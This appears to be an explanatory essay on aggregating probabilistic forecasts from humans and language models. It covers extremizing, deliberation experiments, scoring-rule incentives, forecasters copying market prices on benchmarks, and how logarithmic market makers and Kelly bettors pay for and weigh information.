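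In a large crowd, the minimal pivot usually corrects too little. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. Many people see the same few flips, half of which land heads, and each also sees some private flips, which average 70% heads across the crowd. If everyone gives the two sources equal weight, the mean forecast is 60%. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) shows that this 10-point bias doesn't shrink as the crowd grows, because every new member also counts the shared flips.

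Each person expects the others' private flips to match their own forecast, so the guesses average 55%, halfway between 50% and 60%. The minimal pivot adds the 5-point gap to the mean forecast of 60% and gives 65%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds the gap twice and gives 70%. Rilling proved that, for large crowds in this model, doubling the gap is the largest correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple mean. Doubling isn't safe for small crowds, and would give 104% for the two forecasters with independent clues.

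Rilling compared these methods on data from 12 experiments. The doubled correction beat the simple mean in all 12, and in eight of them it was the best of seven methods. In a coin experiment where only some people had private flips, the correction cut the typical error from 12.8 percentage points to 9.4. But on 96 first-round games in a college basketball tournament, it improved the Brier score only from about 0.188 to 0.186. In their online companion, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true bias was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%.

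Peker and Wilkening use the same guesses to estimate the forecasters' prior. Someone with no private evidence expects others to give the same forecast on average, so the researchers plot guesses against forecasts and find where the fitted line predicts a guess equal to the forecast. (The surprisingly popular method, which also uses such guesses, picks the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted.)

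All of these experiments used people. To make good guesses, a language model would have to know roughly what the other forecasters had read. An operator who runs all the forecasters can compare their documents, so these methods seem more useful for combining forecasts from several companies that keep their research private.

### Should the forecasters talk first?

Forecasters that share their reasoning can correct mistakes that no formula could. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In groups of three, the models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

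| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split among members | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split among members | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

A gain of 0.02 is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 71.4% instead of 70%. The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether discussion spreads information, because the background information didn't significantly improve the forecasts even before the discussion.

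In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found more consistent gains with three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar, their average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.230 individually, 0.195 after averaging each trio's answers and 0.164 after discussion. Discussion also reduced error more than letting the models revise after seeing only one another's numbers. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, on this task or when judging research papers.

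The same researchers had the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. On 31 of them, the combined forecast from trios that had talked was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts (p = 0.0016). But favourites won 35 of the 44. If the small models had been hedging, talking may have helped simply by making them more confident in the favourites, which extremizing the average could have done with less computation. Google's model alone also beat the groups that talked. The best single model beat them in three of the study's four tasks, though it wasn't always the same model.

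Instead of a discussion, an operator can have another agent read all the forecasts and reconcile them. The AIA developers found that a language model that only read the ten forecasts and their reasoning did worse than the simple mean (0.1168 against 0.1140) because it gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor that identified disagreements and ran new searches to resolve them scored 0.1125. Its forecast replaced the mean only when its confidence in the change was high.

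The supervisor's advantage of 0.0015 over the mean is weak evidence, because the paper gives two scores for a single run on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, that differ by more than that. The paper also reports the same score, 0.1076, for both the complete system and the statistical correction, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts have been extremized.

Whichever method an operator chooses, collecting separate forecasts before any discussion is safer. In experiments on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings, Da and Huang (2020), *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, hid other people's forecasts from randomly selected users. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently, and Estimize later hid the forecasts from everyone. Language models may respond differently, but saving their first answers takes little effort and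 lets the operator check whether the discussion helped.

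## What happens when each forecaster is paid only for its own accuracy?

The way a sponsor pays forecasters affects what evidence they look for. The simplest scheme pays each forecaster separately under a proper scoring rule, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. But it pays a copy of another forecaster just as much as a forecaster with new evidence.

Suppose a sponsor pays $100 times the amount by which a forecaster's logarithmic score exceeds that of a 50% forecast. A forecaster that forecasts 70% earns $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't. If 70% is its actual estimate, its expected payment is $8.23. Since the payment doesn't depend on other forecasts, ten copies that read the same article and forecast 70% have a combined expected payment of about $82. Their pooled forecast is still 70%, which has an expected payment of only $8.23 under the same rule.

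The table extends this to forecasters who each have a clue that is right 70% of the time. It shows the value of the best possible combined forecast at the sponsor's own rate, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Forecasters | Total expected pay | Value if all have the same clue | Value if the clues are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| 2 | $16 | $8 | $15 |
| 10 | $82 | $8 | $47 |

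With two independent clues, the sponsor pays roughly what the information is worth. With ten, it overpays even if they are all independent, because each new clue reduces the uncertainty by less. If a run costs $1, an operator expects to make about $7 on every extra copy it enters. The sponsor could allow only one entry per developer, but developers who use the same model and read the same articles would still be selling it the same forecast.

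Paying forecasters separately also draws them to the same sources. Suppose one source is right 70% of the time and an independent one 65%, and both cost the same to read. A forecaster that reads only one will pick the better source, because it expects $8.23 from that one and $4.57 from the other. If nine others have already read the better source, a tenth reader adds nothing to the pool, whereas reading the weaker source would have made the pool worth $3.85 more. A forecaster would read both if the second cost less than $3.85, but so would everyone else. This incentive may be one reason the top independent developers in Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5 models.

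### Paying more for being right when others are wrong

A sponsor could instead pay more to forecasters who are right when most others are wrong. Hong, Page and Riolo simulated this in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (2012), with 101 agents predicting whether an outcome would be good or bad. The outcome depended on a weighted sum of several attributes, each either +1 or −1. Each agent paid a small cost for every attribute it watched and learned from experience which predictions paid best. The group's prediction was a majority vote.

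Individual pay gave agents the same amount for every correct prediction, while market pay split a fixed pot among the agents who were right. Some agents learned alone, and others could copy the methods of agents who had earned more. The table gives the group's accuracy with five equally important attributes, when an individual agent was right about 69% of the time.

| | Learning alone | Copying allowed |
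|---|---|---|
| Individual pay | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| Market pay | 96.4% | 95.4% |

Market pay helped because an agent earned more by watching a neglected attribute. With nine attributes of random importance, the ranking of the four arrangements by group accuracy was the reverse of their ranking by individual accuracy.

Market pay doesn't always create enough variety. In another case, one of four attributes predicts the outcome correctly 87.5% of the time and each of the others 62.5%. The group would always be right if fewer than half the agents watched the best attribute and fewer than half watched any two of the others combined. But everyone watches the best attribute under individual pay, and Hong and colleagues calculate that about 72% still do under market pay. Those agents win every vote, so the group is right 87.5% of the time under either scheme.

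*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2017) models agents who each watch one factor, vote as it indicates, and gradually imitate those who earn more. With 10,000 factors, paying each agent for its own accuracy drew almost everyone to the most important factor. Under market pay, 90% of the factors got essentially no attention, and the group was right only about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% if agents had spread out evenly. Mann and Helbing proposed paying agents only when they are right and fewer than half of the group agrees with them, which brought accuracy close to 100%.

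Minority rewards work in the model because they pay out only when the majority is wrong. Agents watching neglected factors then earn more and attract imitators, until the number of agents watching each factor is proportional to its importance. At that point the vote matches the outcome and the payments stop.

This result depends on the factors completely determining the outcome. Real events also involve luck. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and a well-informed majority predicts it, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. In those cases, a minority reward will pay only those who predicted the less likely outcome.

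Agents in Mann and Helbing's model also can't vote against their own evidence, but real forecasters can, and under both schemes they sometimes expect to earn more by doing so. Suppose a forecaster believes "yes" has a 70% chance and expects 80% of the others to vote "yes" whatever the outcome. If those who vote correctly share a pot worth $1 per forecaster, its expected payment is 0.7/0.8, or about $0.88, for voting "yes" and 0.3/0.2, or $1.50, for voting "no". With a minority reward of $1 instead, it would get nothing for "yes" and an expected $0.30 for "no".

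*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) finds that when people decide one after another, a small degree of competition usually makes the majority more accurate, although it makes each individual slightly less accurate. The benefit requires that people are rewarded only when they are right. A rule in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) goes further by rewarding or penalising a member only when removing its opinion, or adding a copy of it, would change the group's prediction.

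### When only the winner gets a prize

Most forecasting competitions rank the entrants and reward those at the top, which encourages entrants to exaggerate their confidence. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own scores. In this model, they should usually report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

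Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

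Contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data science site Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration can sometimes make the pooled forecast more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues mention earlier work in which forecasters had both public and private evidence, and the simple average of their strategic forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. This is plausibly because a simple average overweights evidence that everyone has, while forecasters trying to stand out rely more on their private evidence. But better combining rules can correct for shared evidence while keeping reports honest.

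Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many possible winners, so some changes in a report can't affect the result. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With n entrants, each one's chance is:

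1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score can be 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, the first forecaster believes she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Honesty is now the better strategy, but the lottery is close to a coin toss. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning.

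To favour skill more strongly, the researchers suggest holding a lottery for every question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. However, this method guarantees honest forecasts only if entrants treat the questions as unrelated, which would be unreasonable for twenty questions about the same election.

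In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used these lotteries. Organisers prefer a winner who doesn't depend on a random draw, and the lotteries also need many more questions to identify the best forecaster. *WOMAC* instead proposes scoring each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, chosen to fit outcomes on other questions. An entrant who sensibly gave 6% to an event with a 5% chance would then lose little if it happened.

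On past forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that forecasters do best under it by reporting honestly, and their theory assumes that entrants' forecasts are independent given the truth. If most entrants run the same model, the benchmark could mostly reflect that model's forecasts, and an entrant with better evidence would lose points for disagreeing.

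### Scores relative to the crowd

Metaculus compares bots by their peer scores, which measure how much better each forecast is than those of the other entrants. If p is the probability that a bot gave to the actual outcome, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that its peers gave, its score is:

100 × ln(p/g)

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had proposed a similar payment: each forecaster's score minus the average of the others' scores. Subtracting that average doesn't change a forecaster's best report, because its report can't affect the others' scores. This holds if the forecaster is maximizing its expected score, but a prize for finishing first would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

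Paying for peer scores would fix the extreme case of ten identical copies, because everyone scores zero if everyone says 70%. It would only partly fix other cases. Suppose one of ten forecasters has evidence for 70% and the other nine say 50%. The informed forecaster expects 8.2 points, as before. If five forecasters have the same evidence, each expects 4.6 points, for a total of 23. The total payment for the same evidence keeps rising until half the forecasters have it, and those points come from the forecasters without it.

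A forecaster can also earn points by copying the average of the other forecasts when they disagree. If two others forecast 50% and 90%, a third that reports their logarithmic pool, 75%, scores 11.2 whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of the others' probabilities is 0.67 for "yes" and 0.22 for "no". These add up to less than 1, while a forecast's probabilities add up to 1, so a forecast can beat the benchmark on both outcomes. An entrant without access to the others' forecasts could still approximate them by running the most popular models and pooling the results, which may produce a useful forecast but requires no new evidence.

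In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to have higher peer scores (r = 0.34). This is only a hint that borrowing others' forecasts raises a bot's score, because none of the survey's 33 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Copying a market price

ForecastBench shows how much an accuracy score can reward repeating the market price. On its market questions, forecasters see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market, using data up to 11 August 2026. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries had significantly worse Brier scores than the market and none had significantly better ones. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to a significantly better score. They beat the market by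 0.022 and 0.017, differences that would have been significant without the correction.

Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. That later price reflected ten more days of news and had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price they saw. An entry that copied the price it was shown would have scored about 0.008 worse than the benchmark and could have been among the 442. Dominus also gives a fairer comparison, in which 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying the price they were shown would have.

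The benchmark's organisers also ran their own models on the same questions with and without the price. On an index where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So most of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

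If a sponsor had paid for these forecasts at $100 times the improvement in Brier score over always saying 50%, an entrant who copied the shown price would have earned about $16.60 per question. If all 527 entrants had done so, the sponsor would have paid about $8,700 per question for copies of a price it had supplied.

If forecasters were paid only for improving on the shown price, a forecaster that copied it would earn nothing, and honesty would still be the best strategy. But ten identical forecasters that improved on the price would each collect the full reward. To avoid this, the benchmark must include the other forecasters' information. A market maker can do this by paying each trader in turn for improving on the latest price, and a sponsor can do it by paying each forecaster for its contribution to the pool.

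Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting for themselves or repackaging market prices. It noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model was shown. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment concludes that such a system is structurally unable to resist a market overreaction. That goes too far, since the evidence covers only a small number of rate decisions and an operator could withhold the price.

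Being close to the price doesn't prove that a forecaster copied it, as Dominus acknowledges. Dominus adds that outside teams don't publish their prompts, and that the test with and without prices covered only the organisers' own models. About half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so any competent forecaster would often have been close to the price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Their result is also based on just 57 resolved questions from 2024, while some AI entries answered more than 3,000.

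An entry that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined, as the AIA developers found with their own system. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, reports that leading models added almost no information to the market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added much more in the one round available for them. The two studies tested different forecasters, so both could be right.

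### Scoring rules as training rewards

In training, developers can also reward each run only for its own accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, reports training gpt-oss-120b separately under five proper scoring rules, using 7,076 news questions for training and 965 others for testing. The rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" rules, one that emphasised errors at low probabilities and one that emphasised errors near 50%.

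The algorithm drew eight forecasts per question and rewarded each one relative to their average, much as a peer score does. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on the test questions.

| Training reward | Average single run | Median of five runs | Gain from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 |
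| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 0.0032 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 0.0032 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 0.0030 |

Training with each reward improved the forecasts but cut the gain from repeated runs by roughly half or more. Part of the training's benefit probably came from reducing random variation between runs, which taking a median would have partly removed anyway. Brier training improved a single run by 0.0213 but the median of five runs by only 0.0178.

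The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, less random noise or better use of information. The forecaster trained on the Brier score used information better, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had less noise. When they trained each version three times, that difference persisted but the difference in accuracy did not, with average Brier scores of 0.1662 for Brier training and 0.1651 for logarithmic training. Because averaging already reduces noise, an operator who plans to average many runs should care more about how well the forecaster uses information than about how noisy it is.

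The paper suggests that models trained with different rewards might make complementary errors and combine well, but it didn't test this. I expect a small benefit at most. The models started out identical and trained on the same questions, and the five rules all favour the same honest forecast, so more training might make the models more alike. The length of their reasoning also varied about sevenfold, which might explain some of the differences between them. To be worth doing, combining one run from each model would have to beat 0.1610, the score from combining five runs of the Brier-trained model.

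## How does a logarithmic market maker pay for new information?

A logarithmic market maker pays each forecaster for improving on the forecast before it, so a forecaster that just copies the previous forecast earns nothing. The economist Robin Hanson designed it to fix problems with two older methods. An ordinary betting market needs people who want to bet against each other. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that if one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves don't, nobody will take the other side of the bet. Scoring rules can draw information out of a single person, but they leave the sponsor to combine the separate forecasts.

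In Hanson's solution, forecasters take turns using the same scoring rule. The sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace it with a new one. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Its report doesn't affect the score being subtracted, so for any single report it does best by stating what it believes. But a forecaster that can trade again later might do better by withholding information. The difference between the scores can be negative, so each forecaster must first deposit the most it could lose.

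With a logarithmic score multiplied by a number b, a forecaster that moves the probability of an event from p to p′ receives b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

### From scores to shares

Traders usually see this rule as a machine that sells shares. Each share pays $1 if a particular outcome occurs. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show that the machine can work out what to charge from a single cost function. If q₁ to qₙ are the numbers of shares it has sold in each of n outcomes, the function is:

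C(q) = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

A trade costs however much it increases C. The price of a tiny extra amount of outcome i is the slope of C:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

These prices always add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities.

To see that the shares produce the same payments as the scoring rule, take the logarithm of the price and multiply by b. The result is b × ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). A trader who changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q) and receives qᵢ′ − qᵢ if outcome i occurs. The profit is therefore:

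(qᵢ′ − C(q′)) − (qᵢ − C(q)) = b × ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ)

Suppose b is 100 and a forecaster moves the price of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70. It buys 84.73 shares for $51.08, or about 60 cents each. If the event happens, the forecaster collects $84.73, for a profit of $33.65. If not, it loses the $51.08.

### The sponsor's bill

Suppose successive forecasters move the price of the outcome that eventually occurs from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂, and so on up to a final price of p_T. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the payments telescope, meaning that all the intermediate prices cancel:

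b × ln(p₁/p₀) + b × ln(p₂/p₁) + … = b × ln(p_T/p₀)

The sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices, no matter how many forecasters trade in between. Since no price can exceed 1, the sponsor can't lose more than b × ln(1/p₀). If the market opens with n outcomes at equal prices, that limit is b × ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the limit is $69.31.

The table shows a market with b = 100 that opens at 0.50. The second forecaster is a copy of the first and has read the same article, while the third has new evidence. The last column uses each forecaster's own estimate of the probability.

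| Forecaster | Price moves | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 to 0.70 | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| Copy | stays at 0.70 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Third | 0.70 to 0.85 | $19.42 | −$69.31 | $6.11 |

If the copy mistook the price of 0.70 for independent support, it would count the same evidence twice and push the price to about 0.845. It would then gain $18.80 if the event happened and lose $65.92 if it didn't. If 0.70 is the right probability, the copy should expect to lose $6.62. Whoever noticed the mistake and moved the price back to 0.70 would expect to gain the same amount, so the double counting would cost the sponsor nothing.

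Under a logarithmic market maker, ten copies of one forecaster that all forecast 70% can expect $8.23 between them, instead of the roughly $82 they could expect if each were paid separately. Ten forecasters with independent clues, each right 70% of the time, can expect about $47 between them, the full value of their information. The first can expect $8.23 of that and the second $6.94.

### Paying for what everyone knew

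The copy earned nothing only because it traded second. If it had traded first, its expected profit would have been $8.23 and the original forecaster's would have been zero. When many operators have read the same article, the market pays the fastest one. Suppose a run costs $1 and eight operators have an equal chance of trading first. Each expects to earn about $1.03, just enough to cover the run, so together they may spend $8 on reading one article, although the sponsor pays for its information only once.

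A sponsor can avoid paying for familiar information by opening the market at its own best estimate. Hanson shows that this minimises the sponsor's expected cost. If the forecasters eventually become certain of the outcome, that expected cost is b times the entropy of the opening price:

b × (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

For b = 100, this is about $69.3 at an opening price of 0.50 and $61.1 at 0.70. The difference is the $8.23 the first forecaster would have expected to earn by moving the price to 0.70. So a sponsor could pay $1 to run a popular model once and open the market at the model's forecast. But the sponsor's greatest possible loss would rise to $120.40, which it would pay if the market opened at 0.70 and forecasters correctly became certain of "no". Opening at a good estimate also doesn't help with news that arrives later, when the fastest reader still collects the payment.

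The number b sets how much the sponsor pays for information. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect a question's importance, and that a sponsor might lower it once a key fact becomes public. Lowering b is safe, but raising it in the middle of a market can let a trader profit whatever happens. Suppose b is 50, the price is 0.50, and a trader learns that b will soon rise to 100. The trader moves the price to 0.90 before the change and down to 0.70 after it. With no other trades in between, the trader gains $4.26 if the event happens and $29.39 if it doesn't.

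A larger b also makes the price harder to move. With b = 100 and a price of 0.50, buying one share raises the price by about a quarter of a cent. Doubling b would halve that movement and raise the sponsor's greatest possible loss from $69.31 to $138.63. Other formulas can't do much better. Chen and Pennock prove a limit which implies that any market maker in a two-outcome market must risk losing at least $50 if its price never moves by more than a quarter of a cent per share.

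### How far can one trader move the price?

In the worked market, the first forecaster had to deposit $51.08 and the third $69.31. A trader with less money has to stop sooner. If it can afford to lose m dollars, the highest price it can reach from p satisfies:

1 − p′ = (1 − p) × exp(−m/b)

With only $30, the third forecaster could have moved the price from 0.70 to 0.78 but not to 0.85. The sponsor would then have seen only part of the new evidence.

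Limited budgets are a bigger problem near certainty. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.99 when the price is 0.90 must risk $230 for an expected profit of about $7. That 3% return is unattractive if the question takes a year to resolve.

On a yes/no question, a trader with a limited budget still moves the price towards its belief. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proves that this can fail when one market covers two independent yes/no events. No smooth market scoring rule can then lead such a trader to move the prices straight towards its beliefs.

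The formula also shows that traders with the same belief can pool their budgets without coordinating. Three copies of a forecaster with $10 each can move the price as far as one copy with $30, because the exponents add. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) calls this budget additivity and shows that some other market makers don't have it. Budget additivity helps the sponsor when a forecaster with good evidence has too little money, but it also lets an operator with many copies defend a price against someone who disagrees.

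Risk-averse traders stop short even when they have plenty of money. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, analysed traders with exponential utility, who become no bolder as they grow richer. After repeated trading, the market settles at a weighted combination of the traders' beliefs and the opening price. For a yes/no question, the combination is a logarithmic pool:

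log-odds of the price = (b × opening log-odds + sum of tᵢ × trader i's log-odds) / (b + sum of tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is trader i's risk tolerance in dollars. The opening price acts like an extra member of the pool with weight b, so the higher the sponsor sets b, the more influence its starting guess has. If b and t are both 100, a lone trader who believes 0.70 moves the price only from 0.50 to 0.60.

The market pools beliefs differently under other assumptions. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work showing that, with a logarithmic market maker, traders who don't mind risk but have limited budgets bring the price to their median belief. It also finds that the order of trading can affect the final price under some common attitudes to risk, but that the effect fades as the number of traders grows. If traders have unlimited money, don't mind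 risk and trade only once, order matters a great deal because the last trader replaces the price with its own belief.

### Learning from the price

The market maker leaves traders to combine the evidence and rewards those who do. In the worked market, the third forecaster's new evidence would have supported a probability of only about 0.71 by itself. The forecaster reached 0.85 by treating the price of 0.70 as a sign of evidence different from its own and multiplying the two sets of odds. If it had ignored the price and reported 0.71, the market would have ended far too low, and the forecaster's expected payment would have been about 58 cents instead of $6.11.

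A forecaster may find it hard to know what evidence the price already reflects. Suppose it has a clue that supports 0.70, and the first trader has already moved the price to 0.70. If it seemed equally likely beforehand that the first trader had the same clue or an independent one, the best forecast is about 0.75, as in the earlier example of two agreeing forecasters. The forecaster can expect to earn 70 cents by moving the price there. If it could find out what the first trader had read, its expected payment would rise to about $2.08, because it would leave the price alone if the clue was the same and move it to 0.845 if the clue was independent. The market therefore gives traders some reason to investigate one another's sources, but no way to do so.

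Limited money makes prices even harder to interpret. A price of 0.66 might come from a trader who believed 0.66 or from one who believed 0.95 and ran out of money.

People seem to make only part of this inference. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets by Page and Siemroth, who found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. It also cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly disturbed prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Traders may have treated the disturbed prices as evidence, or they may not have thought them worth correcting.

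### Ten copies with ten budgets

When traders stick to their own beliefs, money decides how much each belief counts. The clearest result comes from the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and therefore its long-run growth. If the price is m and a trader believes the probability is p, the rule tells it to bet this fraction of its wealth on "yes":

(p − m) / (1 − m)

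A trader whose belief p is lower than m instead bets (m − p)/m of its wealth on "no". *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out the price when every trader follows this rule. Its market has an auctioneer who matches buyers with sellers and takes no profit, instead of a subsidized market maker.

Suppose a trader with wealth w bets on "yes" and the event happens. Each dollar it bet returns 1/m dollars, and its wealth becomes w × p/m. Someone who bet on "no" also ends up with w × p/m. Since the auctioneer neither adds nor removes money, total wealth must be the same before and after:

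sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ) / m = sum of wᵢ

Solving for m shows that the price is a linear pool of the traders' beliefs, an average in which each trader's weight is its share of the total wealth.

This brings back the echo, because copies with separate budgets make the same evidence count more than once. Suppose one article supports "yes" by odds of 7 to 3, and another independent article supports "no" equally strongly. The right forecast is 0.50. If two forecasters each read a different article, follow the Kelly rule and have $100 each, the price is also 0.50. But if ten copies have read the first article and each has its own $100, the price is (10 × 0.70 + 0.30)/11, or about 0.66. If the ten copies shared a single $100 budget, the price would return to 0.50.

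At a price of 0.66, each copy loses an average of $2.67, and the forecaster that read the other article gains an average of about $27. The market pays the right forecaster, but the price is still wrong because the copies have ten times as much money and don't learn from the bets against them.

Wealth does correct the price over time if traders carry it from one question to the next. After each event, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that this is Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth in place of prior probabilities. In one simulation, they gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs about the event's probability, spread between 0 and 1. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then wealth was concentrated among traders who put the probability at about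 2/3.

The number of questions a lone forecaster needs to match the combined wealth of ten copies of another forecaster depends on how much more accurate it is. If the true chance is 0.30 on every question, and it forecasts 0.30 while the copies forecast 0.70, it needs about seven questions on average. If the true chance is 0.85, and it forecasts 0.85 while the copies forecast 0.70, it needs about 38.

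Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, over any sequence of questions, the market's total logarithmic loss can't exceed the best trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. This limit is 0.69 if that trader starts with half the money and 2.40 if it starts with an eleventh. Over 100 questions, the difference between the two limits is only 0.017 per question, so I think the echo is a serious problem mainly in short contests and in systems that give every copy a fresh budget for each question.

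But the guarantee compares the market only with its best single trader. If two Kelly bettors have independent evidence and each believes the probability is 0.70, the price will be 0.70 however long they trade, although the right forecast from their combined evidence is 0.845.

A trader can also bet a fixed fraction of the amount the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as averaging the trader's own belief with the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount based on that average. If each of the ten copies bet a tenth of the recommended amount, together they would have the influence of one copy betting the full amount. Someone who runs all the copies could impose this rule, but separate operators might not know how many others were using the same model.

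The echo also appears with a logarithmic market maker. If b and every trader's risk tolerance are 100 and the market opens at 0.50, the formula for risk-averse traders gives a price of 0.50 when one trader forecasts 0.70 and another forecasts 0.30. With ten traders at 0.70 and one at 0.30, the price rises to 0.65. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, ten copies of a small model started with $100 each, and their market was no more accurate than a single copy.

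### Logarithmic markets, auctions and polls

Most evidence about how well these markets forecast comes from human traders. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of two kinds of play-money market, which covered the same 147 questions, most of them about world events. In one, people traded with a logarithmic market maker. In the other, a continuous double auction, they posted offers to buy or sell and waited for another trader to accept.

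The logarithmic market had a Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the auction (p = 0.024). This score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a constant forecast of 50% on a yes/no question would score 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Hanson expected a market maker to help most when there were few traders. The results weakly support that prediction. The auction tended to do worse on questions with fewer traders (r = 0.17), and the logarithmic market's estimated lead shrank from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 when it closed.

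In the next season, Atanasov and colleagues compared logarithmic markets with prediction polls on 136 questions. In the polls, people stated probabilities and discussed them in teams. The researchers combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and extremizing the result. Each method had an ordinary crowd of more than 400 people and a smaller crowd of superforecasters.

| Crowd | Logarithmic market | Team poll |
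|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

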